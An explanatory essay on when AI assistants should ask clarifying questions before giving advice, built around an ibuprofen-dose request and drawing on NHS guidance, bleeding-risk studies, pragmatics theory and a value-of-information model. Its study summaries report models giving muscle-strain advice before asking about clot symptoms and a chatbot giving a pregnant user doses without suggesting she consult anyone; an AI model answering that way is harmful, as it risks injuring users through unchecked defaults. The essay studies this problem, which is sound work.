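# When AI assistants should ask clarifying questions instead of assuming defaults

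## Requests that leave out a fact the answer depends on

People often tell an AI assistant very little about themselves, so a request may leave out a fact the answer depends on. The assistant can ask a clarifying question to get that fact, or it can guess. A guess is fine for most requests, but when someone wants advice about a medicine, a wrong guess can hurt them, and they may not realize they left anything out. An assistant under-asks when it fails to request a fact that would have changed its advice, and over-asks when it requests facts that would not have. Over-asking takes time and patience, and people may give up before they get an answer.

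Suppose a person types, "How much ibuprofen for back pain?" *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*, a page from Britain's National Health Service, gives the usual adult dose as one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day, with at least four hours between doses and no more than six tablets in 24 hours. The person should stop after ten days unless a doctor advises otherwise. The page also includes the statement "Most adults can use ibuprofen", so an assistant that repeats this dose will be right for most adults who ask.

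But the request leaves out who will take the tablets. For a four-year-old, the NHS's *Ibuprofen for children* gives a dose of 7.5 ml of infant liquid (150 mg), with six to eight hours between doses. Two adult tablets contain 400 mg, more than two and a half times as much. Tablets are usually for children aged 12 and over, and babies of three to six months can have ibuprofen only if they weigh more than 5 kg.

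If the person is pregnant, the NHS advises avoiding ibuprofen unless a doctor or pharmacist recommends it, and paracetamol is usually the better choice. The answer also depends on how many weeks pregnant they are. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2020) warned that from about week 20, ibuprofen and related painkillers (NSAIDs) can cause rare but serious kidney problems in the unborn baby and leave too little fluid around it. From about week 30, they can also close a blood vessel near the baby's heart too early. The FDA had 35 reports of the kidney and fluid problems up to 2017, including five newborn deaths, but could not estimate how likely the harm is.

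Blood thinners also change the answer. *Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs with anticoagulants after venous thromboembolism* (Grove and Schmidt, 2024) covers 51,794 Danish patients who had started a blood thinner after a clot in a vein. They had 3.5 bleeds per 100 patient-years without NSAIDs and 6.3 with them, or about one extra bleed for every 36 people treated for a year. The adjusted rate was 1.79 times as high with ibuprofen as without any NSAID, and 4.10 times as high with naproxen. *Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs in anticoagulated patients with atrial fibrillation* (Schmidt, 2025) reports a similar increase among 114,119 patients with an irregular heartbeat, with one extra bleed for every 43. Both studies were observational, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the gap, but the two large cohorts agree fairly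 well.

Asking a question does not always reveal kidney disease, which is on the NHS list of reasons why ibuprofen may not be suitable. The danger comes mainly from long use or high doses. In a survey by the charity Kidney Care UK, around three quarters of people with chronic kidney disease had not known before their diagnosis that painkillers like ibuprofen could affect the kidneys. In a related report by the charity, 11% discovered that they had the disease by seeing it in the NHS App. A person may therefore leave the fact out because they do not know it matters, or because nobody has told them they have the disease. Asking helps in the first case, but in the second the person will honestly answer "no", and only their medical record would reveal the disease.

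### Decisive facts and defaults

A decisive fact is a fact about the user or situation that would change which answer is safe. When a user asks what dose of a painkiller to take, age, pregnancy, kidney disease and use of blood thinners are all decisive. Many other facts would only make the reply feel more personal. For example, whether the pain began in the garden or at the gym usually doesn't change the dose. A fact can be decisive for one request and irrelevant to the next, even with the same user.

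One way to find out whether a reply missed a decisive fact is to give the fact to a grader and not to the assistant. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) does this. The grader, itself a language model, reads a profile of the user along with the reply, under the instruction "The AI doesn't know the user's background - only you do", and scores how safe the advice is for that one person. If the score moves when the profile changes and the reply stays the same, something in the profile was decisive. (That assumes the grader judges well, which is a separate worry.)

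A default is the value an assistant assumes for a fact that nobody has given it, usually the most common one. An assistant that gives the standard adult dose of a drug assumes that the person taking it is an adult, is not pregnant, has healthy kidneys, and takes no blood thinner. Each of these defaults is probably right, but the advice is more likely to be wrong than any one of them, because a single wrong default is enough to make it wrong.

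Every assistant has to rely on some defaults. The NHS lists eight groups of reasons why ibuprofen may not suit an adult, not counting other medicines the person takes. Confirming each one would be tedious for someone with a sore back, so the assistant has to choose which defaults to check.

### Other kinds of gap

A missing fact is easy to confuse with other reasons why an assistant might hesitate, and they call for different remedies.

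In the ibuprofen request, the assistant knows what the user is asking but lacks a fact about the world that the answer depends on. An ambiguous request is different because the assistant does not know what the user is asking. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for the roster of "the giants", which could mean a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York or a baseball team in Japan.

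A request can also rest on a false premise. If a user asks how many days ibuprofen takes to cure a slipped disc, the assistant should explain that ibuprofen relieves pain and swelling but doesn't cure the disc. Sometimes the model lacks the information, as when someone asks whether the FDA changed its ibuprofen warning last week. The user can't supply it, but a web search might. The missing fact can also be the user's purpose. A parent who has just found an open packet and a person thinking of self-harm could both ask how many tablets make an overdose. The purpose can determine the right response, but a person who wants to hide it has a reason not to answer a clarifying question truthfully, unlike someone who forgot to mention a blood thinner.

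Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *AbstentionBench*, a large collection of questions that models should not answer outright. Their "underspecified context" is close to a missing fact, and their "underspecified intent" is close to an ambiguous request, though they add that their categories overlap. In their opening example, a dog owner whose vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give but doesn't state the dog's weight. This example may be too easy, because anyone who tries to multiply by the number of kilograms will notice that it is missing. The ibuprofen request has no such cue, so an assistant can produce a complete, fluent and accurate-looking dose without noticing that it lacks a fact.

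*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes a model that answers without enough information as having answered a different question from the one the user meant. For example, an assistant that gives the adult dose has correctly answered "How much ibuprofen can a healthy adult take?", but a user who is buying it for a child meant to ask about a child's dose.

### Six ways to respond

An assistant that receives the ibuprofen request has six responses open to it. Each relies on something going right.

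| Response | What the assistant might write | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Who is it for, and how old are they? Are they pregnant, do they have kidney problems, and do they take a blood thinner or any other medicine?" | The user replies, and knows the answer |
| Look it up | "Your medication list includes apixaban, a blood thinner. Please check with a pharmacist or doctor before you take any ibuprofen." | A record exists, it is up to date, and it belongs to the person who will take the tablets |
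| Conditional answer | "Adults can take one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day. Check with a pharmacist first if you are pregnant, have kidney disease or take a blood thinner. Children need a different dose." | The user reads to the end and recognises their own case |
| Stated assumption | "I'm assuming this is for you, and that you are an adult, not pregnant, with healthy kidneys and no other medicines. If so, take one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day. Tell me if any of that is wrong." | The user notices the error and corrects it |
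| Silent assumption | "Take one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day, at least four hours apart." | The default happens to be true |
| Decline | "I can't advise on doses. Please ask a pharmacist." | The user goes to the pharmacist |

A conditional answer lists the cases in which it does not hold and leaves the user to decide whether any of them apply. A stated assumption tells the user which default was used so that they can correct it. The two can look almost alike, and wording matters in both. A woman who is 24 weeks pregnant and reasonably does not think of pregnancy as a health condition would probably not correct an answer that begins "Assuming you have no health conditions."

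Declining to give a dose can still leave the user at risk. They may go to a pharmacist, who will ask the right questions, or they may just take whatever dose a relative remembers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". It also tells the model to avoid assuming too much about what the user wants and to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". That last phrase fits the Giants example better than the ibuprofen one. The ibuprofen request isn't ambiguous, so a model that followed the phrase literally might not ask anything.

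OpenAI's guidance is more explicit about missing context. The assistant should check the context and trusted sources before asking the user, and it may use any combination of asking, stating assumptions, making an informed guess and suggesting what would improve the answer. Normally it should attempt the task and mention what else would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious. Asked about colleges in Rochester, it should assume the user means Rochester, New York, and say so. Given a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, it should ask for the name of the medicine, and OpenAI marks a guess of "ibuprofen" as a violation. The ibuprofen request falls somewhere between these examples, but unlike the photograph, it contains no obvious sign that something is missing.

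When an assistant gives advice and asks questions in the same reply, the order matters. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested three models on four scripted patients in July 2026. Of the 12 first replies, 9 offered self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions, and 8 asked at least three questions relevant to urgency, so at least five did both. One patient wrote only that a leg was sore, "maybe pulled it". Later turns revealed one-sided swelling after a long journey and the use of hormonal contraception, which together suggest a blood clot. Before asking anything about clots, all three models had already given advice for a strained muscle, including ibuprofen or acetaminophen (paracetamol). A person in pain may well stop reading at the dose and miss any questions that follow. Each case ran only once per model,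 so these counts illustrate the problem but don't show how often it occurs. Hua and colleagues accept that some interim advice can be reasonable, but they are concerned about advice that leads the patient to settle on a harmless explanation.

A combined reply to the ibuprofen request could start with the question ("Is this for you, and are you pregnant or on any other medicines?") so that a user who reads only the first line sees the most important part. The adult dose and the cases in which it does not apply could follow.

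### Between a leaflet and a consultation

The writer of a medicine leaflet has one text for every reader and can't find out who is reading, so a conditional answer is the only sensible form. The NHS page gives a dose, then a long list of people who should check first, and readers must work out which items apply to them. A chat assistant can write the same list, but if it never asks questions, it gives up its main advantage over the leaflet, which is that it can ask two questions and leave out the nine-tenths of the list that doesn't apply.

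A doctor or pharmacist seeing a patient in person has more information than a chat assistant. They can often see that the patient is a child or visibly pregnant, and both professions have standard questions they ask even if the patient volunteers nothing. A doctor can also examine the patient, check their record and book another appointment. A chat assistant usually has only what the user types. Some assistants can look up missing facts in earlier conversations or connected records, but the account holder's record doesn't help if she is asking about medicine for her son. Follow-up is also rare, and a user who takes a suggested dose and starts to bleed may never return to the chat.

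An assistant's inability to examine a patient may matter less than one would expect. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which doctors diagnosed 80 new patients from the referral letter and the patient's history alone. In 66 cases, that diagnosis agreed with the one they finally accepted. The doctors had the referral letter and knew what to ask, but the result still suggests that an assistant confined to conversation could find out a great deal if it asked questions.

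### Evidence that bears on the choice

Theories of conversation cover implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without saying it. They therefore bear on whether an assistant may take a user's silence about pregnancy as a sign that there is none. In decision theory, the value of information is how much learning a fact before making a decision improves the expected result. It can be used to weigh a question's benefit against the burden of asking it, but only after somebody has supplied the probabilities and the harms. Professions' question lists record what advisers have come to think worth asking, in settings where the client is usually present and expects to answer.

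The two main kinds of test for models are single-reply and interactive. A single-reply test can show whether a model notices that a fact is missing, but not what it would do with the fact. Kirichenko and colleagues count a question, a caveat, a partial answer and a flat "I can't answer" all as abstention, which suits their purpose but combines responses that the table above lists separately. In an interactive test, the model can ask questions, and a simulated user, a program that plays the person, replies. The details of that program affect the result. Hua and colleagues added a simulated user for two of their cases because their fixed scripts supplied the decisive facts at set points, whether or not the model had asked. A simulated user also never loses patience or leaves, so these tests are poor evidence about whether a model asks too many questions.

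Trials with people can show what users leave out and whether questions bring it out, although participants acting out a written scenario are not worried about their own health. Records of real use come closest to the situation itself. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines health conversations from four countries of the Global South and scores each one twice, without and with the profile built up from the user's messages. Among the harmful replies, it lists 18 cases of unsafe medication or dosage advice, including one that gave a pregnant user specific doses without suggesting that she consult anyone. The study acknowledges that the prompt for the second scoring also adds a step that summarises the profile, so part of any difference could come from the prompt. The safety scores also assess only the text of the replies, and a chat log cannot establish whether the pregnant user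 took those doses or what happened to her if she did.

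## What a listener may infer when a fact is not mentioned

When a woman asks how much ibuprofen to take for back pain and doesn't mention being pregnant, most listeners will assume she isn't. People often draw conclusions like this, usually correctly, and philosophers and linguists have explained in some detail why they are reasonable. Most of that work concerns ordinary conversation, in which both sides know roughly what the other needs to hear, but someone who consults an expert often doesn't know which facts the expert needs.

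### Grice's maxims

The philosopher Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that talk is usually a cooperative effort in which people share some purpose and expect each other to contribute what it requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle and divided the more specific rules under it, or maxims, into four groups. Quantity requires a contribution to be "as informative as is required" and no more. Quality requires speakers to say only what they believe and have adequate evidence for. Relation is the rule "Be relevant", and Manner covers clarity, brevity and order. Grice thought people have similar expectations when they aren't talking. Someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

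Because listeners expect speakers to follow the maxims, a speaker can convey something without saying it, which is what Grice meant by an implicature. In a quantity implicature, the listener draws a conclusion from the fact that the speaker could have said more. John Stuart Mill described one in 1867, in a passage that the chapter *Saying, meaning, and implicating* quotes. If someone tells a parent "I saw some of your children today", the parent may infer that they did not see them all. In Grice's terms, the parent could reason like this:

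1. The speaker said "some of your children".
2. "All of your children" would have told me more, and I would have wanted to know.
3. I have no reason to think the speaker is being unhelpful, so they would have said "all" if they had good grounds for it.
4. Therefore they either believe that "all" is false or do not know whether it is true.
5. They know how many children I have and could see who was there, so they must know.
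6. Therefore they believe that they did not see all of them. They can expect me to work this out and have done nothing to stop me, so they have conveyed it.

Mill saw that the conclusion depends on step 5, because the parent has to presuppose that the speaker knew whether those were all the children. That step is missing in one of Grice's examples. Two people are planning a holiday in France, and when one asks where a friend lives, the other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The reply is too vague to be useful, so the listener concludes that the speaker doesn't know which town. An omission can therefore convey either "no" or "I don't know," and the listener has to know something about the speaker to tell which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* treats this ambiguity as a serious difficulty for Grice's theory, because the maxims alone do not determine which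 conclusion the listener should draw.

### The argument from the user's silence

Applied to the ibuprofen request, the argument is short. If the user were pregnant, she would have said so. She didn't say so, and therefore she isn't pregnant. But "she would have said so" is true only if all of the following are true:

- She knows that she is pregnant.
- She knows that pregnancy affects whether she should take ibuprofen.
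- She thinks the assistant doesn't already know.
- She is willing to mention it.

A user who doesn't mention that she is pregnant may not know yet, just as some people with kidney disease haven't been diagnosed. She may have mentioned the pregnancy in another chat last month and expect the assistant to remember. Or she may not have told anyone, and may share the account with her family.

The weakest assumption is that she knows pregnancy matters. People consult experts partly because they do not know which facts matter, and in trials they do leave out relevant ones. Grice noticed a version of this problem when discussing why "X is meeting a woman this evening" suggests that the woman is not X's wife. He compared information to money, because people often give it without knowing what the recipient will use it for. The listener may later have questions that the speaker could not have predicted.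 Grice's answer was to include a detail if it is likely to settle many such questions. That is reasonable advice for two people gossiping about a friend, but a patient can't follow it without knowing which details a pharmacist would use.

Grice's maxims even give the user a reason to leave facts out. Someone who mentions her pregnancy, her medicines and her kidney history when asking about a sore back seems to be saying more than the question requires. Grice thought that surplus information could mislead, because listeners look for a point in it. A user may therefore keep a request short simply to be considerate.

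Grice also said that a listener works out an implicature using background facts that both people have and that both know or assume they share. Most customers do not share a pharmacist's knowledge of who should avoid ibuprofen.

An example with invented numbers shows how much an assistant can infer from a user's silence. Suppose 1,000 women ask the ibuprofen question and 40 of them are pregnant. Of those 40, 38 know that they are pregnant, 19 of the 38 know that it matters, and 17 of the 19 mention it. That leaves 983 women who don't mention pregnancy, of whom 23 are pregnant. Silence therefore lowers the chance of pregnancy from 4% to about 2.3%, which is much less than it would if pregnant women could be relied on to mention it. Of the 23 who stay silent, 19 know that they are pregnant but not that it matters, and they are the ones who most need the warning.

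Philosophers disagree about whether leaving something out can be an implicature. Grice defined implicature as meaning one thing by saying another, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes what people express by *not* speaking. *Omissive Implicature* (Swanson 2016) argues that omissions can have implicatures too. In some contexts, a person who doesn't say something conveys that they lacked sufficient reason, all things considered, to say it. If a woman asks about painkillers without mentioning pregnancy, this is a weaker conclusion than "she is not pregnant", because she may be pregnant and think it has nothing to do with painkillers. *Conversational silence, reconsidered* (Klieber 2024), which mainly concerns people who say nothing at all, points out that silence can lead an audience to think someone approves when the person meant nothing by it. An assistant may be making the same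 mistake when it treats a user's silence about a fact as a "no".

According to Swanson, a listener can infer the most from an omission when the speaker was under some pressure to mention the fact. A user who makes a one-line request about back pain is under no pressure to mention pregnancy. But if the assistant asks, "Are you pregnant, or taking any other medicines?" and the user replies, "Just something for hay fever", the assistant can infer more from the omission, because the user now knows that pregnancy matters. The reply still isn't a "no", and a careful pharmacist would probably ask again.

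### Filling in the usual case

Later linguists tried to explain more directly why listeners assume the ordinary case. *Conversational implicature* (Allott, 2018) explains that they wanted a procedure people could carry out in conversation, with fewer principles than Grice's. Laurence Horn kept the requirement of truthfulness and reduced the rest to two principles: say as much as you can, and say no more than you must. "He entered a house" suggests that the house was not his own, since otherwise the speaker could have said "his house". "He broke a finger" suggests that the finger *was* his own, which the speaker leaves out because the listener will assume it.

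For the ibuprofen request, both of Horn's principles lead to the same default, that the user is not pregnant. A pregnant user who was saying as much as she could would have mentioned the pregnancy, and a user with nothing unusual to report has no need to say so.

Stephen Levinson's *Presumptive Meanings* (2000) gives three rules of thumb for what listeners infer. *Review of Levinson, Presumptive Meanings* (Bultinck, 2001) illustrates them with the sentence "There's a blue pyramid on the red cube". The first is "what isn't said, isn't", so the listener concludes that there is no cone on the cube. The second is that a simple description refers to the stereotypical case, so the listener assumes that the pyramid rests directly on the cube. The third is that unusual wording indicates an unusual situation, so a "blue cuboid block" probably isn't a proper cube.

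Bultinck explains that the rule "What isn't said, isn't" relies on obvious contrasts between words, such as "some" and "all". No word in "How much ibuprofen for back pain?" has "pregnant" as its obvious alternative, so the rule doesn't let an assistant conclude that the user isn't pregnant. The rule about stereotypes better supports the default, because it leads the listener to picture an adult in ordinary health asking about their own back and ordinary tablets. The rule about unusual wording could help an assistant decide when to ask. Someone who types "How much ibuprofen is OK for a person in my condition?" probably has a reason for putting it that way, and the assistant should ask what the condition is.

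Levinson justifies these rules partly by speed. People pronounce words about four times more slowly than they can plan or understand them, so a speaker saves time by leaving the listener to fill in whatever is predictable. Someone typing with a thumb has even more reason to be brief. In ordinary talk, a wrong guess usually does little harm. If a friend says "Sam broke a finger" and the finger was someone else's, the next sentence will probably clear it up. But if an assistant guesses wrong about whether a user is pregnant, the dose it gives will look normal, so the user has no reason to correct it, and any harm comes after the conversation has ended. Listeners also choose a default because it is common, without considering how badly things could go for the exceptions.

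Another problem with using these theories to justify medical defaults is that they are about what a speaker *means*. When the user asks about back pain, she means her own back, and a listener who assumes this has understood her correctly. But she doesn't also mean that she isn't pregnant. She is asking about herself, whatever her condition, so an assistant can understand her question perfectly and still not know whether ibuprofen is safe for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* makes the related point that Levinson's default meanings seem to belong more to the hearer than to the speaker, since the hearer assigns them based on the hearer's own assumptions.

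The same entry describes the default logic that Raymond Reiter published in 1980. Its rules have this form:

A : B / C

The rule allows someone who has established A to conclude C, as long as nothing they know rules out B. For example, A could be "this person wants a dose of ibuprofen", and B and C could both be "this person is a healthy adult who is not pregnant". Only contrary information can block the conclusion, so an assistant that knows almost nothing about the user can reach it more easily than one that has read her medical record. That is tolerable if a mistake would only be embarrassing, but when a mistake could injure someone, a lack of contrary information is a poor reason to be confident that the user is healthy and not pregnant.

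Critics doubt that Horn's two principles can explain even the simple examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they ask how the same principles can lead a listener to infer that the broken finger is the man's own but the house is somebody else's. If the critics are right, Horn has described customs that speakers of a language pick up, and a designer will also need medical knowledge to know which default is safe.

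### Relevance theory

In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber (2004) do without the maxims and the cooperative principle. On their account, a remark is more relevant when it lets the listener draw more worthwhile conclusions and takes less effort to process. A speaker invites the listener to presume that the remark is worth that effort and is the most relevant one compatible with the speaker's "abilities and preferences". Listeners try the easiest interpretation first and stop as soon as one meets their expectations.

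In one of their examples, Mary, who is allergic to chicken, phones her host to ask what is on the menu. "We are serving chicken" is more relevant to her than "We are serving meat", because she can conclude more from it. But a host who doesn't know about the allergy can't see why, and might say "meat" and think that was enough.

According to the theory's stopping rule, a listener who hears the ibuprofen request will settle on the easiest reading, that an ordinary adult wants an ordinary dose. Wilson and Sperber accept that the first satisfactory interpretation may be wrong, but they consider it the best a rational listener can do. That is a fair standard for understanding a sentence, but a pharmacist who has understood the request still has to decide whether the tablets are safe for the customer.

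Relevance theory allows more explanations for silence than Grice's theory does. Wilson and Sperber say that if a person doesn't answer a question, the listener can conclude that the person is either unable or unwilling to answer. They argue that Grice's framework allows a speaker to convey only inability, because an unwilling speaker is no longer cooperating. The same two possibilities apply to a fact that nobody has asked about. A user who doesn't mention a pregnancy may not be pregnant, but she may also be pregnant and not realize that it matters, or prefer to keep it private. Relevance theory gives the assistant no general reason to assume that she isn't pregnant.

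Relevance theory also doesn't help an assistant decide how hard to look for other interpretations, because it provides no measure of either benefit or effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics, and Sperber and Wilson themselves, accept that relevance in this technical sense cannot be measured.

### What an unqualified answer implies

A user can also draw conclusions from what an adviser does not say. In another of Grice's examples, a stranded driver says they are out of petrol, and a passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver can infer that it is open, or at least may be.

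Now suppose a customer asks a pharmacist the ibuprofen question, and the pharmacist replies, "One or two tablets, up to three times a day." The customer can reason that the pharmacist knows who should avoid ibuprofen, wants to help, and wouldn't recommend a dose without adequate evidence that it was suitable. Since the pharmacist asked no questions, the customer can infer that nothing they left out matters.

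The customer has much better grounds for drawing an inference from the pharmacist's silence than the assistant has for drawing one from the user's, because a pharmacist knows which facts matter and has professional and legal duties to ask about them. Grice also observed that people expect more from a helper who has already started to help. A stranded driver has only a mild expectation that a stranger will stop, but once the stranger is working under the bonnet, the driver expects much more, unless the stranger is plainly incompetent.

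The two inferences can reinforce each other. The customer doesn't mention her pregnancy because she assumes the pharmacist would ask if it mattered, and the pharmacist doesn't ask because he assumes a pregnant customer would mention it. Both assumptions are reasonable, but neither person has checked. The customer has better reason to rely on the pharmacist than he has to rely on her, so it makes more sense for him to ask.

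If the customer is pregnant, the pharmacist's reply is misleading even though the dose is correct for most adults. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker who conveys something false through implicature misleads the listener but does not lie. Checking each sentence of an assistant's reply for accuracy would therefore not detect the problem.

Asking only some of the necessary questions can strengthen the false impression. If the pharmacist asks "How old are you?" and then gives the dose, the customer may reasonably think that only age mattered. An assistant that asks about age but not pregnancy could leave a pregnant user more confident in the dose than if it had asked nothing.

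A speaker can cancel a conversational implicature by adding a few words. The pharmacist could say, "That's the usual adult dose, but I haven't checked whether it's right for you, and it may not be if you're pregnant." Conditional answers and stated assumptions work the same way. A general disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor" is less effective. It may lower the user's trust in the reply, but a user who sees it under every answer has no reason to connect it with her pregnancy.

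### Whether this holds for a machine

By Grice's definition, a person who conversationally implicates something must think that the listener can work it out. It is disputed whether a language model thinks anything in the required sense. If it doesn't, its unqualified answer has no implicature in Grice's strict sense.

The user can still draw the same conclusion, because they only need to regard the assistant as a knowledgeable adviser who is trying to help. Some sentences also suggest things by custom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Some athletes smoke", which suggests that not all athletes do, even though a speaker can use it without meaning that. An instruction to "take one or two tablets", given in reply to a personal question, plausibly works in a similar way. Readers will take it to apply to them, whatever produced it.

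Whether users are right to draw the conclusion depends on how reliably assistants ask when something matters. A current model can usually give a good list of who should avoid ibuprofen, so it has the knowledge that the inference requires. But it may not go through that list before it recommends a dose, just as the models Hua and colleagues tested gave advice on a sore leg before asking about clots. For now, the absence of a question is weaker evidence when it comes from a chatbot than when it comes from a pharmacist.

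A user who read the chatbot's replies like a medicine leaflet would be safer in this respect, because they would look for the exceptions. Chat makes this harder because the replies address the user directly and repeat details from the question. If someone writes that they hurt their back gardening, and the reply mentions gardening, the dose it gives looks as if it was chosen for them, even though the assistant may not have checked anything.

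The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how philosophers are increasingly interested in whether speakers are accountable for obvious interpretations they did not intend. If speakers are accountable, it may not matter much whether the model meant anything. A developer can foresee how people will read a dose stated without qualification, and can train the model to ask first or to cancel the implication.

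### How people check that they have understood each other

Listeners can ask instead of relying on inference. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) analyses how people do this, including in a recorded conversation where Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?", and answers "no" only after he says "yeah". Clark and Brennan argue that Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until Barbara had checked it.

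In a process called grounding, a speaker presents an utterance and the partner accepts it by giving some evidence of having understood. Both are trying to reach the mutual belief that the partner has understood the speaker "well enough for current purposes" (Clark and Schaefer, 1989, *Contributing to Discourse*). A nod may be enough, and so may an appropriate answer, since it shows how the partner understood the question. When accuracy matters, people often do more. In Clark and Brennan's data, one person reads out a book's identification number, "F six two", and the other repeats it and waits for a "yes" before saying thank you.

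Strictly speaking, grounding is about understanding, which may help explain why an assistant that has learned from ordinary conversation would ask about "the giants" but not about pregnancy. It needs to know which team the user means to understand that question, but it can understand the ibuprofen request without asking anything. That meets the standard if the only purpose is to understand the question, but not if the purpose is to find a dose that is safe for this person.

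People also need stronger evidence that they have been understood when the stakes are higher. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of Don, who is arranging to meet someone. If he really hates being stood up in public places, he will need strong evidence that the other person has understood. An assistant could likewise ask for more evidence of what a user means before giving a drug dose than before giving a recipe.

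Clark and Brennan also argue that people in conversation try to minimise their combined work, from the start of a contribution until both accept it. They reject the idea that a good speaker should make a complete and perfect request at the first attempt. Saying something incomplete and letting the other person help often takes the least work. This is especially useful when speakers don't know enough about their partner to word things properly. In one experiment, a speaker trying to identify an abstract figure said, "the next one's the person ice skating that has two arms?" The rising tone invited the partner to say whether the description was enough.

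A user who types nine words about back pain may be doing much the same thing. To include every fact that might matter, she would have to write out her medical history, most of which would be irrelevant. It is less work for both of them if she sends a short message and the assistant asks for what else it needs. On this view, her not mentioning pregnancy doesn't suggest that she isn't pregnant, because her message is only a first attempt and she expects the assistant to ask about the rest.

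Users may not plan this carefully around what the assistant knows. *Unconfounding Common Ground* criticises many experiments on shared knowledge because a simpler theory, that participants rely only on what they themselves know, could explain the results. To show that people use shared knowledge, an experiment has to keep the information the same and vary only whether both people have it. If users also rely only on their own knowledge, they will leave out whatever seems unimportant to them, without considering what the assistant is missing.

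Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), as summarised by Clark and Brennan, found that speakers prefer to correct themselves and to start the correction without prompting. Clark and Brennan explain this partly by effort, since a prompt from the other person usually adds turns to the conversation. An assistant can wait for the user to correct a typing error, but a user who doesn't know that pregnancy matters will see nothing in her request to correct. She may never add the missing fact unless the assistant asks for it.

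## Weighing the risk of a wrong assumption against the cost of a question

An assistant advising a user with a sore back has a reason to ask about pregnancy, because a pregnant user may not mention it unless asked. It has similar reasons to ask about kidney disease, blood thinners, stomach ulcers and asthma, but many people will have given up by the fifth question. Decision theory offers a way to work out which questions are worth asking.

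### What a fact is worth

Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, set out how to calculate the value of information in *Information Value Theory* (1966). This value is the expected result of deciding after learning a fact, minus the expected result of the best decision without it.

In Howard's example, a company is bidding for a contract. Its costs could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from 0 to 2, with all values in each range equally likely. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its costs before bidding would add only 1/96. Learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, doubling the expected profit, because it would change the company's bid far more.

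Learning a fact has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same decision. An assistant therefore usually doesn't need to ask whether the user's pain began in the garden or at the gym, even if it has no idea what the user will reply. Howard's wider point was that the importance of an uncertainty depends on the consequences as well as the probabilities, so an assistant can be 95% sure that a user isn't pregnant and still have good reason to ask.

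### Comparing three responses

Suppose an assistant can silently assume the usual case, give a conditional answer or ask a clarifying question. Six quantities affect the choice:

- *p* is the chance that the decisive fact applies to this user.
- *H* is the expected harm if it applies and nobody catches it.
- *s* is the share of affected users whom a question catches.
- *u* is the share of affected users who correctly apply a conditional answer to themselves.
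- *c* is the cost of asking, including the user's time and patience.
- *r* is the cost of reading the conditions.

The expected losses are then:

- Silent assumption: pH
- Conditional answer: p(1 − u)H + r
- Clarifying question: p(1 − s)H + c

Asking is better than giving a conditional answer when p(1 − s)H + c < p(1 − u)H + r, which rearranges to p(s − u)H > c − r. The left side is the extra harm a question prevents, and the right side is the extra trouble it causes. If users apply written conditions nearly as well as they answer questions, s and u are close together and a question is rarely worth the trouble.

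The table uses invented numbers: H = 200, s = 0.9, u = 0.5, c = 2 and r = 0.5. The unit is arbitrary, so all that matters is that missing the fact is 100 times as bad as having to answer a question.

| Chance that the fact applies | Silent assumption | Conditional answer | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 2.3% | 4.6 | 2.8 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.2% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.04 |

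With these numbers, the assistant should assume the usual case when *p* is below 0.5%, give a conditional answer when *p* is between 0.5% and about 1.9%, and ask when it is higher. The formula for a conditional answer also works for a stated assumption, with *u* as the share of affected users who notice and correct the error.

The 2.3% in the second row comes from the earlier example of women who don't mention pregnancy. Asking is narrowly the best option there. If a question catches only the 19 of the 23 pregnant women in that example who didn't realise their pregnancy mattered, asking and the conditional answer are equal at about 2.8. Trials with people give some idea of realistic values for *s* and *u*, and studies of how people react to questions do the same for *c*.

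*H* is easy to overestimate because it is an average over everyone who has the fact, most of whom will come to no harm. In the Danish study by Grove and Schmidt, painkillers of this type were associated with about one extra bleed for every 36 people on blood thinners treated for a year. If that risk builds up evenly, a ten-day course would cause about one extra bleed in 1,300 people. An *H* of 200 would then make one bleed as bad as 130,000 people each having to answer a question. At five seconds per question, that is about 180 hours of people's time, which many would think worth spending to prevent a serious bleed.

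### Several questions, and users who leave

A fact that isn't worth asking about by itself may be worth including in a question that covers several. Suppose interrupting the user adds 1.5 to the loss, each item in the question adds 0.5, and reading each condition in a conditional answer adds 0.5. For one fact with a 0.8% chance of applying, the loss is 1.3 for a conditional answer and 2.16 for a question. For four such facts, the loss is 5.2 for a conditional answer and about 4.1 for a single question covering all four, because the user is interrupted only once.

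But people often answer only part of a long question. Someone who is asked about pregnancy, kidney disease, ulcers and other medicines may reply "no, just hay fever tablets" after considering only the last item. In this example, the combined question loses its advantage if it identifies fewer than about 73% of affected users.

An assistant can also ask one question at a time, choosing the most valuable each time and stopping when none of the rest is worth asking. This can save questions, since pregnancy no longer matters if the tablets turn out to be for a four-year-old. But it can also miss facts that are useful only together. In Howard's example, learning both the costs and the rival bid is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. Liquid ibuprofen is a clearer case, because a parent can't work out the right number of millilitres without knowing about both the child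 and the strength of the liquid.
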